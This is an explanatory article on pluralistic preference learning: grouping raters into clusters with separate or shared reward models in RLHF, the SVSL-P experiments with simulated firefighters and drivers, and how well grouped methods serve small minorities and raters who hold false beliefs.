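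The algorithm, SVSL-P, starts from a fixed set of comparisons. It uses a version of EM that assigns each person to the group whose reward best matches their answers, then updates the value rewards and the weights. To avoid poor solutions, it keeps several candidates and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing groups.

Once the fit is good enough, the algorithm begins to explore the environment, using a policy that takes the weights as an input and so can act for any group. At regular intervals, randomly selected people compare trajectories from this exploration. The algorithm then repeats the EM steps, merges groups with nearly identical weights and improves the policy. The later comparisons therefore cover the kind of behaviour that the current rewards encourage, where mistakes in those rewards would do the most harm.

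### Two simulated societies

The researchers tested SVSL-P on two small problems. In the first, 15 simulated firefighters weigh professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives at all costs. Three firefighters share each of five sets of weights. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination, safety and comfort, and 28 simulated people weigh these goals in 14 different ways.

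SVSL is the same grouping method without the later questions. PbMORL is an existing algorithm that learns value rewards but no groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each person to the best match. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the scores measured on new comparisons. The last column is the maximum utility loss, which measures how far the groups' policies fall short of the best available ones in the worst case:

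| Problem | Method | Groups found | Coherence | Representativeness | Conciseness | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Car | SVSL | 1–5 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 18.56 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.78 |
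| Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 1.52 |

SVSL and PbMORL predicted the firefighters' preferences about equally well, but SVSL's policies were useless. A reward can rank a fixed set of trajectories well and still fail when an agent searches for behaviour that scores highly. Asking about the agent's own behaviour, as SVSL-P does, seems to prevent this, although SVSL-P also received far more answers than SVSL.

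SVSL-P clearly outperforms PbMORL on the firefighters problem, but on the car problem the difference in maximum loss is smaller than the variation between runs. SVSL-P used four to six groups for 14 sets of weights, yet matched 91% of people's preferences, so many of those sets must lead to similar choices. Representativeness measures how well each group's reward predicts its members' answers, not whether people with the same true weights ended up together.

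The number of questions would be a serious obstacle with real people. In the firefighter experiment, the algorithm asked 11 agents about 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. The total was about 1.3 million comparisons, or 88,000 per firefighter, and each comparison included a question about overall preference and one about each value. The researchers say that practical use will require fewer questions. PbMORL is even more demanding in one respect, because someone must answer for every possible set of weights, whereas SVSL-P asks people only about their own preferences.

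The simulated people also all understood the values in the same way, so the experiments can't show what happens when a group shares a false belief.

### Language models and raters who disagree

Developers of language models use comparisons in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Using a single reward model for all raters is a form of pooling.

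*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to group the raters. It uses EM and assigns each rater entirely to one reward model. The paper also proves that a single reward cannot fit every group. The gap between the single reward's parameters and a group's own is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Reducing a group's share from 50% to 10% raises this lower bound by 80%.

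Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%, which is worse than chance for the smaller group.

The researchers tested EM on 60 raters in two equal groups, and it sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. They then trained one language model to maximize the reward of whichever group was worst off. Across six simulated groups, its answers beat those of the original model 56.9% of the time on average, compared with 54.0% for a single reward trained on equal groups. Each test used only 50 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance. Adding a constant to a group's reward doesn't change its comparisons, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on where the researchers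 set zero for each group.

In a more recent simulation, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit. They created 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, then used k-means to group them into three clusters by the average embedding and length of their preferred answers. Separate reward models for the clusters predicted 67.9% of choices, compared with 46.9% for a single model. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

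The clusters had an ARI of only 0.44, so imperfect sorting can still be much better than none. However, the single model was a weak baseline, since random guessing would have scored 50%. Length was also one of the groups' main disagreements, and the clustering used it as a feature. All three groups had 20 raters, including the two the paper calls minorities, so the experiment does not show how grouping affects a small group.

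The evidence from real raters is much weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries to learn an embedding for each of 21 raters, then split the raters into two clusters. The clusters' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three are close to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also reports only one overall score for the single model, so readers cannot tell whether the clusters' models did better than the single model on the same raters.

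*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that grouped reward models typically rely on stable, coherent groups, while real preferences may be more fluid. Raters can also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, describes models that give each rater a separate β, but notes that a fixed β doesn't account for context. For example, a rater may judge grammar reliably but medical advice poorly.

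### When a group is small

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps the majority from outweighing a small group, but leaves the small group's model with little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that the MaxMin method served a minority poorly until the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on them. The structure resembles the shared value rewards of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, but the traits have no names. In theory, if each group's reward is learned separately, the error bound shrinks as 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. With shared traits, it shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, this is a tenfold difference, although the group's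 weights must still be learned from its own comparisons.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both approaches with simulated groups. In a film review task, the majority wanted short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text but gave some weight to brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted elaborate ones. The table shows how well the final language model satisfied the minority. With the true rewards, the scores were 0.81 for reviews and about 0.42 for mathematics.

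| Minority share of data | Reviews: separate rewards | Reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: separate rewards | Mathematics: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped the minority at every size in the review task, but only up to 10% in mathematics. The groups had less in common there, so once the minority had enough data, being tied to the majority may have hurt more than it helped. Chance in training probably matters too, since a shortage of data can't explain why the mathematics score with shared traits fell as the minority supplied more data.

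The researchers also gave both methods each rater's group as input. In practice, an algorithm would have to find the small group first, and sorting errors would add to the losses in the table.

### What comparisons can correct

Comparisons let people rank behaviour that nobody demonstrated. None of the misinformed drivers planned to use the main road, but a researcher can show them two completed trips, a 20-minute trip on the main road and a 30-minute trip on the ring road. Most would choose the faster trip, because seeing it completed shows them that the main road is open. If the researcher only asked which road they would take, the drivers would repeat their mistake.

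Showing people a trajectory corrects only the beliefs it contradicts. If the drivers also wrongly thought the main road had dangerous fumes, a recording of a quick trip would not correct that belief. Raters who believe a medical myth will likewise prefer an answer that repeats it. They may form a perfectly pure cluster, and its reward model will learn to favour the myth.

Gorman and Armstrong note that people often do not state their real preferences either, so both statements and actions are imperfect evidence. But statements are sometimes the better guide, as in an experiment they describe where some clicks on links came from users who were having trouble finding information. Counting those clicks as preferences would have rewarded the confusion, but the users' ratings revealed it.

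Grouped reward models treat disagreements about facts the same way as disagreements about values. If 20% of raters want shorter answers, giving them their own reward model respects a real difference. But if those raters believe a myth, their model preserves an error that the other raters might have outvoted in a pooled model. A method that favours the worst-off group could give the error even more influence.

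Questions about named values can help separate the two kinds of disagreement. If the drivers who avoid the main road rate it as less safe than other drivers do, they disagree about the road and not only about how much safety matters. The coherence score will then fall, which gives the researcher a reason to find out who is right. But if every driver has the same false belief about the road, they will all give the same wrong answer, and coherence can still be perfect.
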